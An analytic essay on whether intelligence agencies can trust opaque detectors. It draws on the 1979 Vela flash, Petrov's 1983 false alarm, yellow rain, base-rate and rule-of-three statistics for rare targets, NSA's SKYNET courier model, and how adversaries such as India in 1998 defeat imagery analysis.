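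The United States launched its Vela satellites between 1963 and 1970 to watch for nuclear explosions above ground, which a 1963 treaty banned. The later satellites carried two bhangmeters, light sensors designed to detect the double flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

Barasch (1979), in *Light Flash Produced by an Atmospheric Nuclear Explosion*, explained for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory why such an explosion flashes twice. The explosion creates a fireball with a shock wave at its surface, which glows brightly but hides the hotter gas inside. As the shock wave spreads, it cools and dims, then becomes transparent and lets out the light from inside. This second flash lasts about 100 times longer than the first. In a 19-kiloton test in Nevada in 1952, the first peak came after about 0.3 milliseconds, the dimmest point after 12 and the second peak after 130. Smaller explosions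 reach the dimmest point and the second peak sooner, so specialists can estimate the yield from the timing.

Barasch called this signature "unmistakable". To imitate even a one-kiloton explosion, lightning would need 400 times the energy and 100 times the duration of the most powerful strokes on record.

Turning light into a report took several steps. In each bhangmeter, a silicon photodiode converted light into an electrical signal. The instrument began recording when the brightness and its rate of increase both passed preset levels, according to Wright and De Geer in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*. Technicians at the Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC) read out the data and looked for two humps. Specialists then estimated the yield in several ways, checked that the estimates agreed and compared the two sensors' readings. Aircraft could collect air samples to look for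 radioactive debris. After all this, an all-source analyst might read only that a small nuclear explosion had probably taken place in a certain region.

Engineers calibrated the bhangmeters with a light source on the satellite and with lasers fired from the ground. Sandia Lab News' *Night vision* describes a team using lasers to calibrate the optical sensors on GPS satellites. An analyst with doubts could ask Sandia National Laboratories about the sensors, Los Alamos about fireballs and AFTAC about the readout.

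### The record of 41 confirmed flashes

On 22 September 1979, the satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash. The flash came from somewhere in an area 3,000 miles across that included the southern tip of Africa, parts of the South Atlantic and Indian Oceans, and some of Antarctica. American officials suspected a secret nuclear test by South Africa, Israel or both.

Vela satellites had detected 41 such double flashes before, 12 of them with Vela 6911, and later evidence had confirmed a nuclear explosion every time. These figures come from the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006), which draws on a history by the intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson. Other evidence is consistent with them. *Evaluation of Some Geophysical Events on 22 September 1979* (Hones, Baker and Feldman, 1981) states that intelligence or radioactive debris had verified all past flashes with this signature,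 but gives no number. A White House panel compared the new signal with 12 earlier explosions recorded by Vela 6911.

A perfect run of 41 detections is compatible with a true error rate of about 7%. From 1967, when Vela bhangmeters began monitoring the Earth, to 1979, all known atmospheric tests were French or Chinese, and both countries had established test sites. A flash from a remote ocean was less likely to be a bomb to begin with, so the record could not be applied to it without adjustment.

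### The mismatch between the two sensors

In October 1979, Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, appointed eight scientists, led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to investigate. By 9 November they were already sceptical. The *Evening Report* (1979), a White House memorandum, notes that they had found archived non-nuclear signals that resembled nuclear ones in some key respects. Specialists called the unexplained signals "zoo" events. Estimates of their number ranged from about 70 to several hundred, among hundreds of thousands of recordings triggered by sources such as lightning and cosmic rays.

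The panel's main objection was that the two bhangmeters' readings differed in an unusual way. One sensor was more sensitive, so some difference was expected, but the relationship between the readings should have stayed the same. If the sensors showed 20 and 10 at one moment, then the next time the first showed 20, the second should have shown 10 again. The panel plotted one sensor's readings against the other's for the new signal and the 12 earlier explosions. The new signal's first flash followed the usual path, but its second did not.

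The sensors were about 30 centimetres apart on a satellite 110,000 kilometres up. An explosion on Earth would look the same from both positions, but a speck a few metres away might look brighter from one. The panel therefore suspected that the light had come from close by. It suggested that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors.

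The panel concluded in May 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. Press (1980) gave the panel's reasons in *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*, a memorandum to the director of the CIA. They were the lack of persuasive corroboration, the earlier zoo events and the discrepancy between the sensors. Richard Garwin, a panel member who had worked on nuclear weapons design, had at first put the odds at two to one in favour of an explosion. In *More from a Ruina-panel Member*, Garwin (2019) recalled that he changed his mind as evidence accumulated, partly because the plot showed the signal to be an outlier.

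Anyone with the earlier recordings could have drawn that plot without knowing how a bhangmeter worked. But to interpret it, the panel needed to know how far apart the sensors were, what each could detect and what else might affect their readings.

### The dissent within the agencies

Press acknowledged that officials at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the weapons laboratories were still convinced that the flash came from an explosion, mainly because it looked so much like the flashes from earlier ones, but he objected that the laboratories had found no physical explanation for the discrepancy. Yet a month earlier, G. H. Mauth of Sandia had suggested that stray background light had distorted the more sensitive sensor's readings. The panel had considered a version of this idea late in its work and thought it unlikely.

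Others disputed the meteoroid theory. Scientists at SRI International, a research institute, calculated that two passing meteoroids would produce such a signal only once in a billion years. DIA put the probability that a single meteoroid had caused the signal below one in 100 billion. These figures are strong evidence against these two meteoroid explanations, but they do not give the probability of a bomb, because the signal could have had a cause nobody had thought of. Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* reports that the CIA put the probability of a test at "90% plus".

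The Naval Research Laboratory looked for independent evidence and traced underwater sounds to shallow water near the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa. Its full report came out after the panel's. Jack Varona, a senior DIA official, called the panel's work a "whitewash, due to political considerations". Burr and Cohen (2016) point out in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* that confirming an Israeli test could have undone the peace treaty Carter had just negotiated between Egypt and Israel. Garwin said there had been no apparent pressure and that the members he knew well would have resigned rather than slant their findings.

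The panel's brief may have mattered as much as politics. Jerry Mullins, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalled asking Ruina why the panel had not listed the possible causes with probabilities that added up to one. Ruina replied that his job was to "see if there was any other explanation than a nuclear explosion". Richard Muller, another panel member, said the remark did not reflect the views of the rest of the panel.

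### The later reanalysis

In 2017, Wright and De Geer used declassified reports to develop Mauth's suggestion. A bhangmeter normally compensates for sunlight reflected from the Earth until it starts recording. Its later readings include this background light, which changes as the satellite rotates. The distortion usually became noticeable after about 100 milliseconds, and the panel had cut off its 12 comparison curves where it began. But in some tests of Vela 6911 after the event, the distortion began within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and in one case after only 2. The second flash had peaked at 53 milliseconds, so background light could have caused the mismatch even if the event was a real explosion.

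They also pointed out a memory fault that the panel's report did not mention. From July 1972 to March 1978, Vela 6911 lost everything its bhangmeters recorded after about the first 30 milliseconds, which for most explosions included much or all of the second flash. The satellite detected only one confirmed explosion between the end of the fault and the 1979 flash, and that explosion was too weak to trigger the less sensitive sensor. The last explosion that both sensors recorded in full was therefore in June 1972. The count of 12 confirmed detections did not show that the satellite's most recent data on the disputed feature were seven years old.

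Laser calibration showed that the sensors were working normally. But each laser pulse lasted only about a millisecond and had a single peak, so the calibration could not show how an ageing sensor would respond to a long second flash.

The meteoroid theory also fared badly. The satellite had 26 sides, and debris could promptly enter the sensors' view only if a meteoroid hit one of the six panels next to them. Even then, most of the debris would fly off at right angles to the panel, away from the sensors. Wright and De Geer also point out that both sensors did not record two pulses with the shape and timing of an explosion's in any published zoo event. Their statistical argument is weaker. They estimated that 1.7% of zoo events would be about as faint as the 1979 signal and last more than 100 milliseconds, and took this to mean one event in 5,000. But 1.7% is about one in 59, so at least one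 such signal among the 83 zoo events in their sample would be unsurprising.

They concluded that the flash was probably a nuclear test. A companion paper, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018), added evidence from underwater sound and from radioactive iodine in Australian sheep. The iodine evidence also led to a dispute about an instrument. Wolfgang Panofsky, a panel member, had dismissed the readings because the detector he saw in the laboratory had no shielding. According to a passage Garwin quotes from De Geer and Wright's work, Panofsky had looked at the wrong detector, and the one that measured the sheep's thyroids had four inches of lead around it.

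The dispute continues. At a conference in 2019, Muller put the likelihood of a nuclear explosion "as close to zero as it gets", while De Geer and Wright rejected his facts and reasoning. An analyst who knew only that 41 out of 41 flashes had been explosions could not have judged between them. People who understood the instrument still disagreed, but they could do so more precisely, by asking what might have been near the satellite, when background light began to interfere and when both sensors had last recorded a whole explosion.

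### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

Four years after the Vela flash, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had only minutes to judge a technical warning. He was on duty at a command centre near Moscow that received data from new early-warning satellites, which were designed to detect the heat of missile exhaust. Shortly after midnight, the system signalled that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

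He later gave several reasons. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and the specialists who checked the satellite images could see no missile. He also distrusted the system, which he thought the military had put into service too early. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov was an engineer whose close knowledge of the system supported his distrust of it. But an analyst who knew nothing about infrared sensors could have argued that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. That argument would be just as good a reason to doubt an unexplained detection. The account of Petrov's decision comes largely from his own recollections, and he said he had not been certain at the time.

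Understanding the sensors helped more in finding the cause. Engineers knew that the satellites responded to infrared light, so they could look for other sources of it. In an earlier false alarm, in 1960, an American early-warning system in Greenland mistook the rising Moon for a Soviet missile launch (*Remembering the Vela incident*, 2015). A radar echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, far longer than an echo from a missile, so engineers could design a check to reject it. If a launcher model flagged a barn, its engineers might find no simple rule to prevent the next mistake.

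### Yellow rain

In September 1981, Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in South-East Asia. Refugees from Laos had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that made people ill. A university laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons made by moulds, in a sample of leaf and stem from Cambodia. The American government accused the Soviet Union of supplying the weapons.

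The laboratory used a standard method that chemists understood well, which identifies chemicals by the mass of their molecules and fragments. Even so, other laboratories, including the British one at Porton Down, tested dozens of samples and found no trichothecenes. The yellow spots contained large amounts of pollen, much of which had lost its protein, as pollen does when bees digest it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Thomas Seeley, an expert on bees, went to Thailand and saw swarms of wild honeybees produce showers of yellow droppings. The American government never formally withdrew its accusation, but most scientists who have studied the case reject it.

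In the yellow rain case, a chemist could have fully explained to an all-source analyst how the instrument identified a toxin. That would not have shown whether someone had contaminated the sample, whether mould had grown on it naturally or how often the laboratory reported toxins that were not there. To find out, investigators needed samples from places without attacks, and tests in which the laboratory did not know which samples contained the toxin. Similarly, an explanation of one detection by the launcher model would not replace a measured false alarm rate, and yellow rain shows the risk of accepting even a well-understood method without one.

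### What specialists can check in a learned model

The analysts in these cases did not understand the sensors, but specialists did. The specialists knew why a nuclear explosion produces two flashes and what else might produce light. The builders of a neural network lack comparable knowledge of it because, as *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out, the network develops its own algorithm during training.

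Some philosophers think this kind of opacity matters less than it seems. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses Emily Sullivan's view that opacity limits understanding less than "link uncertainty" does, meaning a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to represent. The paper recommends examining the whole scientific method around an algorithm to see whether it reduces the concern. Physics connects the double flash a bhangmeter detects to a nuclear explosion, but most of the evidence connecting the launcher model's score to launchers has to come from testing.

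Specialists could still do for the model much of what they did for Vela. They could regularly feed it images of known launchers and lorries to see whether its scores had drifted, much as engineers fired lasers at the satellites. They could keep every version of the model and record when the camera or software changed, so they would be less likely to rely on a record seven years out of date. Besides checking the training images and altering parts of a picture, model auditors could compare two models' scores on known launchers, then look for new cases that broke the usual pattern, as the panel did with the two sensors.

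These checks would find many faults and might reveal that a particular detection was unusual, but they would be less useful for predicting faults that nobody had looked for. Barasch could calculate how far lightning fell short of a nuclear flash without waiting for lightning to set off an alarm. Nobody can similarly calculate how closely a crane, a shadow or a pile of logs must resemble a launcher before the model flags it. Auditors have to test such things one by one, and they may leave out something they didn't expect.

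A defender of learned models could reply that experts did not fully understand their sensors either. Wright and De Geer estimated the yield of the 1979 flash with empirical formulas relating yield to the flash's timing, and one of these was less precise for explosions below about 100 kilotons. The United States had relied on the Vela satellites for years without knowing what caused the zoo events, which still had no accepted explanation when the panel met. In the 1990s, two American laboratories fired tiny particles at bhangmeter parts and produced flashes that resembled some of these events, but this did not explain why both Vela sensors would react to the same impact.

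This reply is strong because it shows that agencies have never required a complete explanation of their instruments. But a formula with one or two measured quantities is much easier to examine than a network with millions of weights. Specialists can plot the formula against every known explosion, see where it becomes unreliable and ask which physical factor it leaves out.

Seismologists estimated the yields of underground nuclear tests from the strength of seismic waves, using formulas fitted to explosions of known size, many of them in Nevada. The Nevada formula overestimated yields at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan because the hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the waves' energy. Seismologists could measure this absorption using other seismic waves and correct the formula without knowing the true size of every Soviet test. But if a model trained to detect launchers in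 desert performed badly in forest, engineers who could not explain its detections would probably need images of known launchers in forest to measure the error, and an agency may have very few of those.

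## Whether accuracy can be established for rare events with few known cases

When nobody can explain a model's detections, the case for trusting them depends mostly on tests. Testing is hardest for rare targets such as missile launchers, nuclear explosions and terrorist couriers, because testers have few known cases and false alarms can easily outnumber hits.

### One launcher in 10,000 images

Suppose an agency runs a model over 1,000,000 satellite images, 100 of which show a missile launcher. The model has a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, so it correctly flags 95 images and wrongly flags 9,999 of the other 999,900. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9%.

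The supplier could truthfully call this model 99% accurate, because it sorts about 99 in 100 images correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

If engineers cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the model makes about 100 false alarms and its precision rises to about 49%, so slightly more than half of its flags are still wrong. Better sensitivity would barely help, since finding all 100 launchers would raise precision only to 50%. To reach 95% precision, the model could make no more than five false alarms in the million images, or one in 200,000.

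Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same results. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (sensitivity ÷ false alarm rate)

If one image in 10,000 shows a launcher, and a detector flags 95% of those images and 1% of the others, the probability that a flagged image shows a launcher is about 0.9%. Lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% raises that probability to about 49%.

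Testers can measure the multiplier, but the odds before the flag depend on how many launchers are in the area, which the agency is often trying to find out. The table shows the model's precision for different numbers of launchers, with sensitivity fixed at 95%.

| False alarm rate | 10 launchers in a million images | 100 launchers | 1,000 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 49% | 90% |
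| 0.0005% | 66% | 95% | 99.5% |

If a model had a false alarm rate of 0.01% and an analyst knew only that there were between 10 and 1,000 launchers, the model's precision could be anywhere from 9% to 90%, and more testing of the model would not narrow that range.

### How many test images these rates require

Suppose a model makes no false alarms on n test images. If its true false alarm rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

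p = 3 ÷ n

If testers see no errors in n trials, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial. To show that a model that detects launchers has a false alarm rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 images without launchers, none of which the model flags. If it flags one, they need about 47,000 images in total.

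A good model could easily fail this test. If its true false alarm rate were 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it would have only a 22% chance of processing 30,000 images without a false alarm.

Images without launchers are plentiful, but testers have to confirm that they contain none. If testers drew 30,000 images at random from the million, about three would show a launcher. If they assumed that all 30,000 were empty, a model that found those three launchers would appear to have made three false alarms, a rate of 1 in 10,000. Testers therefore have to investigate each apparent false alarm before they count it.

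The rule also assumes that the images are independent. A satellite photographs a large scene, which engineers cut into smaller images, so 30,000 test images might come from only 300 scenes. If the model raises no false alarms in one corner of a snowy forest, it will probably raise none in the rest, so 100 images of that forest provide much less evidence than 100 independent images. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* deals with a similar problem, because dentists in its three trials had treated the same children repeatedly. The researchers found no side effects, so they could not estimate how strongly outcomes in the same child were correlated. Instead, they calculated upper limits on the side effect rate for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. For 300 scenes of 100 images each, the same correlations would give upper limits on the false alarm rate of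 0.01%, about 0.5% and 1%. With a correlation of 1, 30,000 images without a false alarm would not rule out a model with 0.9% precision.

Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule separately to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. By the same logic, an agency that wants this assurance for snow-covered forest needs 30,000 images of that terrain.

Known launchers are much harder to find than empty images. If the model detects seven out of seven, testers can be 95% confident only that its sensitivity exceeds about 65%, because a model with 65% sensitivity would find all seven about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). This calculation is exact, whereas the rule of three is an approximation that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends only for samples above 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for small studies that also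 works at other confidence levels. At 80% confidence, an agency could claim a sensitivity above 79%. The rule of three gives the 7% limit on the error rate of the Vela satellites' 41 confirmed alarms, but those alarms provide no information about explosions the satellites missed.

To show that sensitivity exceeds 95%, testers would need 59 known launchers, and the model would have to find every one. If it found 19 out of 20, its measured sensitivity would be 95%, but its true sensitivity could be as low as 78%.

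Even so, a fairly small test can be useful. Suppose a model has found seven out of seven launchers and made no false alarms on 30,000 independent images. At the pessimistic limits of those results, its sensitivity is 65% and its false alarm rate is 0.01%, so a flag multiplies the odds of a launcher by 6,500. That would raise the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 39%, which is more than enough to justify a second look but below the 50% needed to report a launcher. The small number of known launchers matters more when the model flags nothing. With 65% sensitivity, it would miss 35 of the 100 launchers, so an analyst should be slow to conclude that an area without flags is empty.

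### SKYNET

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, tried to use a handful of known cases to find rare targets in a project called SKYNET. The main evidence is NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of top-secret slides that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published. The team wanted to find people who used their phones the way known couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders did. It worked from metadata, such as records of calls and locations, not from what people said.

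The model used 80 features of each phone's activity, including how often its owner travelled. The team ran it on about 55 million selectors (identifiers of phones or SIM cards) that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

The team had selectors for only seven known couriers. It held out one courier at a time, trained the model on the other six, and checked how highly the model scored the one held out. For comparison, it drew 100,000 Pakistani selectors at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

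The team's first method scored each selector by its similarity to the couriers' average behaviour. To find half the couriers, it had to flag at least 20% of everyone else. The team then tried a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and the false alarm rate fell to 0.18%. It then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and added phones from those reports to the training data. This reduced the rate to 0.008%, although the model still missed half of the known couriers.

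Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* pointed out that a false-alarm rate of 0.18% would wrongly flag about 99,000 of 55 million selectors. A rate of 0.008% would wrongly flag about 4,400. The NSA did not state how many couriers it thought there were. If there were 100, the model with the lower rate would find about 50 of them, and about 1.1% of its flags would be correct. If there were 1,000, about 10% of its flags would be correct.

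The 0.008% rate was also uncertain, because it came from eight false alarms among 100,000 selectors, which is compatible with a true rate roughly half or twice as high. A bigger problem is that the team set the threshold where the model found half of the seven couriers, so the false alarm rate depended heavily on the scores of one or two people in the middle of that group. If the model found four of the seven, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 18% to 90%. All seven served the same leadership and may have shared habits that other couriers lacked, in which case a courier held out from training was not a fully independent test case.

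Adding the phones from intelligence reports cut the false alarm rate more than twentyfold but slightly worsened a measure of how highly the held-out couriers ranked. With only seven couriers, a change in the scores of one or two could move either figure considerably.

Treating all 100,000 random selectors as innocent probably did little harm. Even if 1,000 of the 55 million were couriers, the sample would have contained only about two.

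NSA also offered evidence from outside the test. Of the 500 selectors the final model scored highest, the agency had already "tasked" 21, meaning it had selected them for surveillance. A random list of 500 would have contained 0.64 tasked selectors on average. The team concluded that it was "on the right track", and the scores were much better than chance. But surveillance targets are not necessarily couriers, and analysts may have chosen some of them because of the same travel patterns the model used. The team did not state on the slides whether the 21 included phones used in training, or what it had learned about the other 479.

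The highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders. NSA labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. The Intercept noted that he already had a terrorist watchlist number, so the model does not seem to have been the original reason for suspecting him. A journalist who meets al-Qaeda's leaders may travel and use a phone much as their couriers do, so the model could have been right that his behaviour resembled a courier's while giving little reason to think he was one.

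Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that random forests were a good algorithm, but he objected that NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and that its validation was inadequate. Others questioned whether the model greatly influenced decisions to kill. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* cites the Guardian writer Martin Robbins, who asked whether and how officials had used SKYNET's results in targeting. According to the Just Security article, such tools were more likely one of several sources that people considered.

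A second set of slides supports this view to some extent. NSA's *SKYNET* presentation on behaviour analytics lists the courier models alongside simpler searches, such as for phones that only received calls or frequently changed SIM cards, and includes a stage for sorting the results. NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used them. It is not publicly known whether the agency refined the model, abandoned it, or ever used its scores in planning a strike. A list with 1% precision would have been a terrible basis for choosing whom to kill. It might have been a reasonable guide to which phones to examine next, although even that use would have exposed many innocent people to surveillance.

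### What a model's record in use leaves out

Checking a model's flags after it enters use cannot fully make up for a small test, because it does not show how many targets the model missed. Suppose the model with the 0.01% false alarm rate searches the million images and produces about 195 flags. Analysts check them all and find 95 launchers. They now have a good measure of the model's precision on those images, but they do not know how many launchers are in the other 999,805, which they have not checked. The agency's records would look the same if the million images had contained 950 launchers instead of 100 and the model had found only a tenth of them.

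Drug regulators try to avoid a similar mistake. In their guidance, they advise against estimating how common a side effect is from the cases that doctors and patients happen to report.

Selective checking can also affect later versions of a model. In their study of British officials, Hughes and colleagues warned of a feedback loop in which a biased model influences the collection of data with the same bias, then gives higher confidence scores to its predictions on those data. For example, if engineers retrain a launcher-detection model on images of the roads it directed satellites to photograph, it may appear more accurate without getting better at finding launchers elsewhere.

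The labels may also be wrong. Analysts who check a flag usually decide from the image whether the object is a launcher, without a site visit. The model's false alarms are likely to be the images that look most like launchers. If analysts recognised 90% of the real launchers among the 195 flags but also accepted 30 of the 100 false alarms, they would record a precision of about 59% instead of the true 49%. The next version of the model, if trained on these labels, would learn the analysts' mistakes, and a test that used the same analysts' labels would count those mistakes as correct.

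### Changes since the test

Test images come from the past, but a war may bring new vehicles, different camouflage and launchers hidden in new places. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on models for unfamiliar conditions and found that changes in weather, surroundings or the appearance of objects often reduce performance, even in large models trained on very broad image collections. The problem is particularly serious in military work because representative images are expensive or impossible to get. Strong results on familiar images did not reliably predict strong results on unfamiliar ones. An enemy who tries to fool the model makes its performance even harder to predict.

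A model may also become less accurate without any obvious change in its surroundings. Hughes and colleagues' finding that 91% of models got worse over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested four standard types of model on 32 sets of data about weather, airline delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data and then measured its errors at various later dates. They chose data without abrupt changes, and models that predicted well at the start.

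Some models deteriorated gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed quite suddenly. On one dataset, a neural network stayed accurate for about a year before its errors began to grow, while a simpler model remained accurate throughout. The errors of some models became more variable even though their typical error stayed low. Changes in the data could not fully explain these patterns, so an agency cannot rely on monitoring its incoming images to tell when a model needs retesting.

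The 91% figure is a poor estimate of how many launcher models will deteriorate, because none of the models in that study analysed images and a launcher's shape changes much more slowly than a share price. But an agency with seven known launchers might not notice a decline for years, whereas weather forecasters find out the next day whether a prediction was right. If a model's sensitivity fell to 80%, it would still find all seven launchers about 21% of the time.

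The agency could watch for a sudden rise in flags, but a rise might mean either that snow had caused false detections or that a missile brigade had arrived. In a guide for senior managers, CREST recommends judging an AI system by external measures as well as by its own performance figures.

### Synthetic images

Engineers can make more launcher images by rendering three-dimensional models of the vehicle or using an AI image generator. They can use these synthetic images for training, testing or both. The main question is whether results on synthetic images transfer to real ones.

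Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested this for training in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026). They collected 959 real photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, including tanks, howitzers and trucks, and set aside 449 for testing. They trained a detection model on different combinations of simulated images and the remaining photographs. Their main score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds vehicles, names them correctly and draws boxes that roughly match their positions.

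| Training images for each type of vehicle | Score on real photographs |
|---|---|
| 150 simulated | 26.6 |
| 8 real | 62.9 |
| 8 real and 150 simulated | 77.8 |
| 24 real | 83.1 |
| 24 real and 150 simulated | 87.9 |

Eight real photographs were far more useful than 150 simulated ones, but simulated images helped a good deal when the team added them to real ones. Adding AI-generated images as well raised the best score slightly, to 88.4. But most of the photographs were close-ups, whereas a launcher in a satellite image may be only a small shape among trees. The team also chose the photographs because they showed these vehicles, so a high score is not evidence that the model would make fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 empty scenes.

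Radar images taken from above are more comparable to satellite images. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), earlier models trained on simulated radar images identified targets in measured ones with accuracies from 65% to almost 95%. One model trained only on simulated images reached almost 71% on a standard set of measured images. Some methods made the simulated images more like real ones, but they required measurements that an agency may be unable to get for a foreign launcher.

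*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes two comparisons in which models trained on AI-generated images did worse than models trained on real ones. It recommends using synthetic images only with great caution and under expert supervision. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that variety in synthetic images often matters more than visual realism. They suggest that a few real images may help so much because such images stop a model from relying on quirks of the simulation. They also doubt that engineers can ever completely close the gap between simulation and reality, since nobody can simulate conditions they have not thought of.

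Real images are so useful for training that an agency with few of them must choose how many to hold back for testing. If it has 30 images of a launcher and trains a model on 24, it has six left for testing, and detecting the launcher in all six would show only that the model's sensitivity exceeds about 61%. The agency could instead test on all 30 by holding out one image at a time and training on the rest, as NSA did with its couriers. But this tests 30 slightly different models, none of which is exactly the one the agency will use.

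Researchers have paid less attention to synthetic images as test cases. In studies that Hofmeijer and colleagues review, synthetic tests improved estimates of performance for under-represented groups and changed conditions, and simulations reproduced many of the trends in real tests. Testers can also change one thing at a time, such as adding snow to a scene while keeping the launcher and trees the same. If the score falls sharply, they have found a weakness to investigate with real images.

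Synthetic tests are much less suitable for showing that a model has a low false alarm rate. A computer could generate 30,000 images of forest roads with no target overnight, but they would contain only the lorries, shadows and log piles that someone had programmed or that the generator tended to draw. If the model flagged none of them, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its false alarm rate only for roads from that simulation.

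### Exercises, hidden tests and later checks

An army can create real test cases by parking launchers in a forest and photographing them from above. The testers then know where every launcher is, and they can include lorries and cranes to measure how often the system mistakes difficult objects for launchers. But the army's own launchers may look different from the enemy's, and its crews may hide them differently. Photographing one launcher 59 times would also be a much weaker test than photographing 59 launchers in different places.

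An agency could also seed its normal flow of images with known cases without telling the analysts which they are. This tests both the model and the people who check its flags under ordinary working conditions. The test needs real images of launchers, or realistic ones made by inserting a launcher into an empty scene. Insertion can leave traces, however. Fokkinga and colleagues noticed that the vehicle and the background differed in sharpness and detail in some of their generated images. They thought this did no harm with large, close vehicles but could matter with small or distant ones. A model that learned to recognise such traces would find the inserted launchers but might still miss real ones.

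Some detections can be checked later, when a source defects, an inspector visits or a better image arrives. The agency can prepare by storing each detection with its score and the model version that produced it, then marking it right or wrong when the evidence comes in. Participants in the study by Hughes and colleagues thought a record of past uses could help analysts judge a model's accuracy. The agency should also store a sample of unflagged images, because otherwise the delayed record, like the immediate one, will leave out the cases the model missed. The answers may take years, and engineers may have replaced the model by then. The cases that get an answer may also be the easier or more important ones.

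Checking a random sample of unflagged images is the most direct way to look for missed launchers, but it takes a lot of work when launchers are rare. In the example, the model missed five launchers among 999,805 unflagged images. An analyst who checked 10,000 of these at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding any. If the analyst found none, then by the rule of three there could still be as many as about 300 missed launchers, and the model's sensitivity could be as low as 24%. At a minute per image, the check would take about 167 hours.

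Analysts can improve their chances of finding missed launchers by concentrating on images that scored just below the threshold, and on places where an agent or an intercept has independently revealed a launcher. If other sources revealed 20 launchers and the model had flagged 12 of them, its sensitivity would be about 60% for the kind of launcher those sources reveal. But a launcher hidden in a way that was absent from the model's training data might score close to zero and also go undetected by the other sources, so analysts would still have to choose some of their checks at random.

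## Whether a record of accuracy survives an adversary who adapts

Snow and new cameras can make a model less accurate by accident, but an army that knows a model is searching for its launchers can deliberately change how the launchers look and keep the changes that work.

A test result applies to later images only if they come from the same population as the test images, with similar kinds of launchers, lorries and roads in similar proportions. In most known images of foreign launchers, the crews did not know that a model would examine them. Once an army learns of the model, it can choose how later images will differ. Suppose a model found 19 of 20 test launchers and missed one under an unusual kind of netting. Its measured sensitivity of 95% is a fair forecast for crews who do not know of this weakness. If the army discovers the weakness and covers every launcher with that netting, the same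 model's sensitivity may fall almost to zero.

Besides hiding real launchers, the army can put out decoys for the model to flag. It can also try to corrupt the training images or labels, which may cause misses or false alarms.

### What decoys do to a flag

When 100 of a million images show launchers, the model with 95% sensitivity and a false alarm rate of 0.01% has a precision of about 49%. If the army puts out 200 decoys and the model flags 180 of them, precision falls to about 25%. If the army also hides its launchers and the model finds only 20 of the 100, precision falls to about 7%. Rerunning the original test would still give a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.01%.

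By Bayes' rule, a flag from this model multiplies the odds of a launcher rather than an ordinary scene by 9,500, but the odds of a launcher rather than a decoy by only 0.95 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.06. The flag is therefore almost useless for telling launchers from decoys.

### India's nuclear tests of 1998

In late 1995, American analysts saw preparations for a nuclear test in satellite images of Pokhran, in India's north-western desert. The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, demanded that India stop. According to *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021), when Indian officials asked why the United States expected a test, Wisner showed them images of vehicles and equipment on the move. India suspended its preparations.

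On 11 May 1998, India surprised American agencies by carrying out nuclear tests at the same site. Clark argues that Wisner's images had taught India the "keys", or signs, that imagery analysts relied on. Crews now worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking spot by dawn. They hid the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and plants. Visiting scientists wore military fatigues to look like the range's maintenance troops in satellite images.

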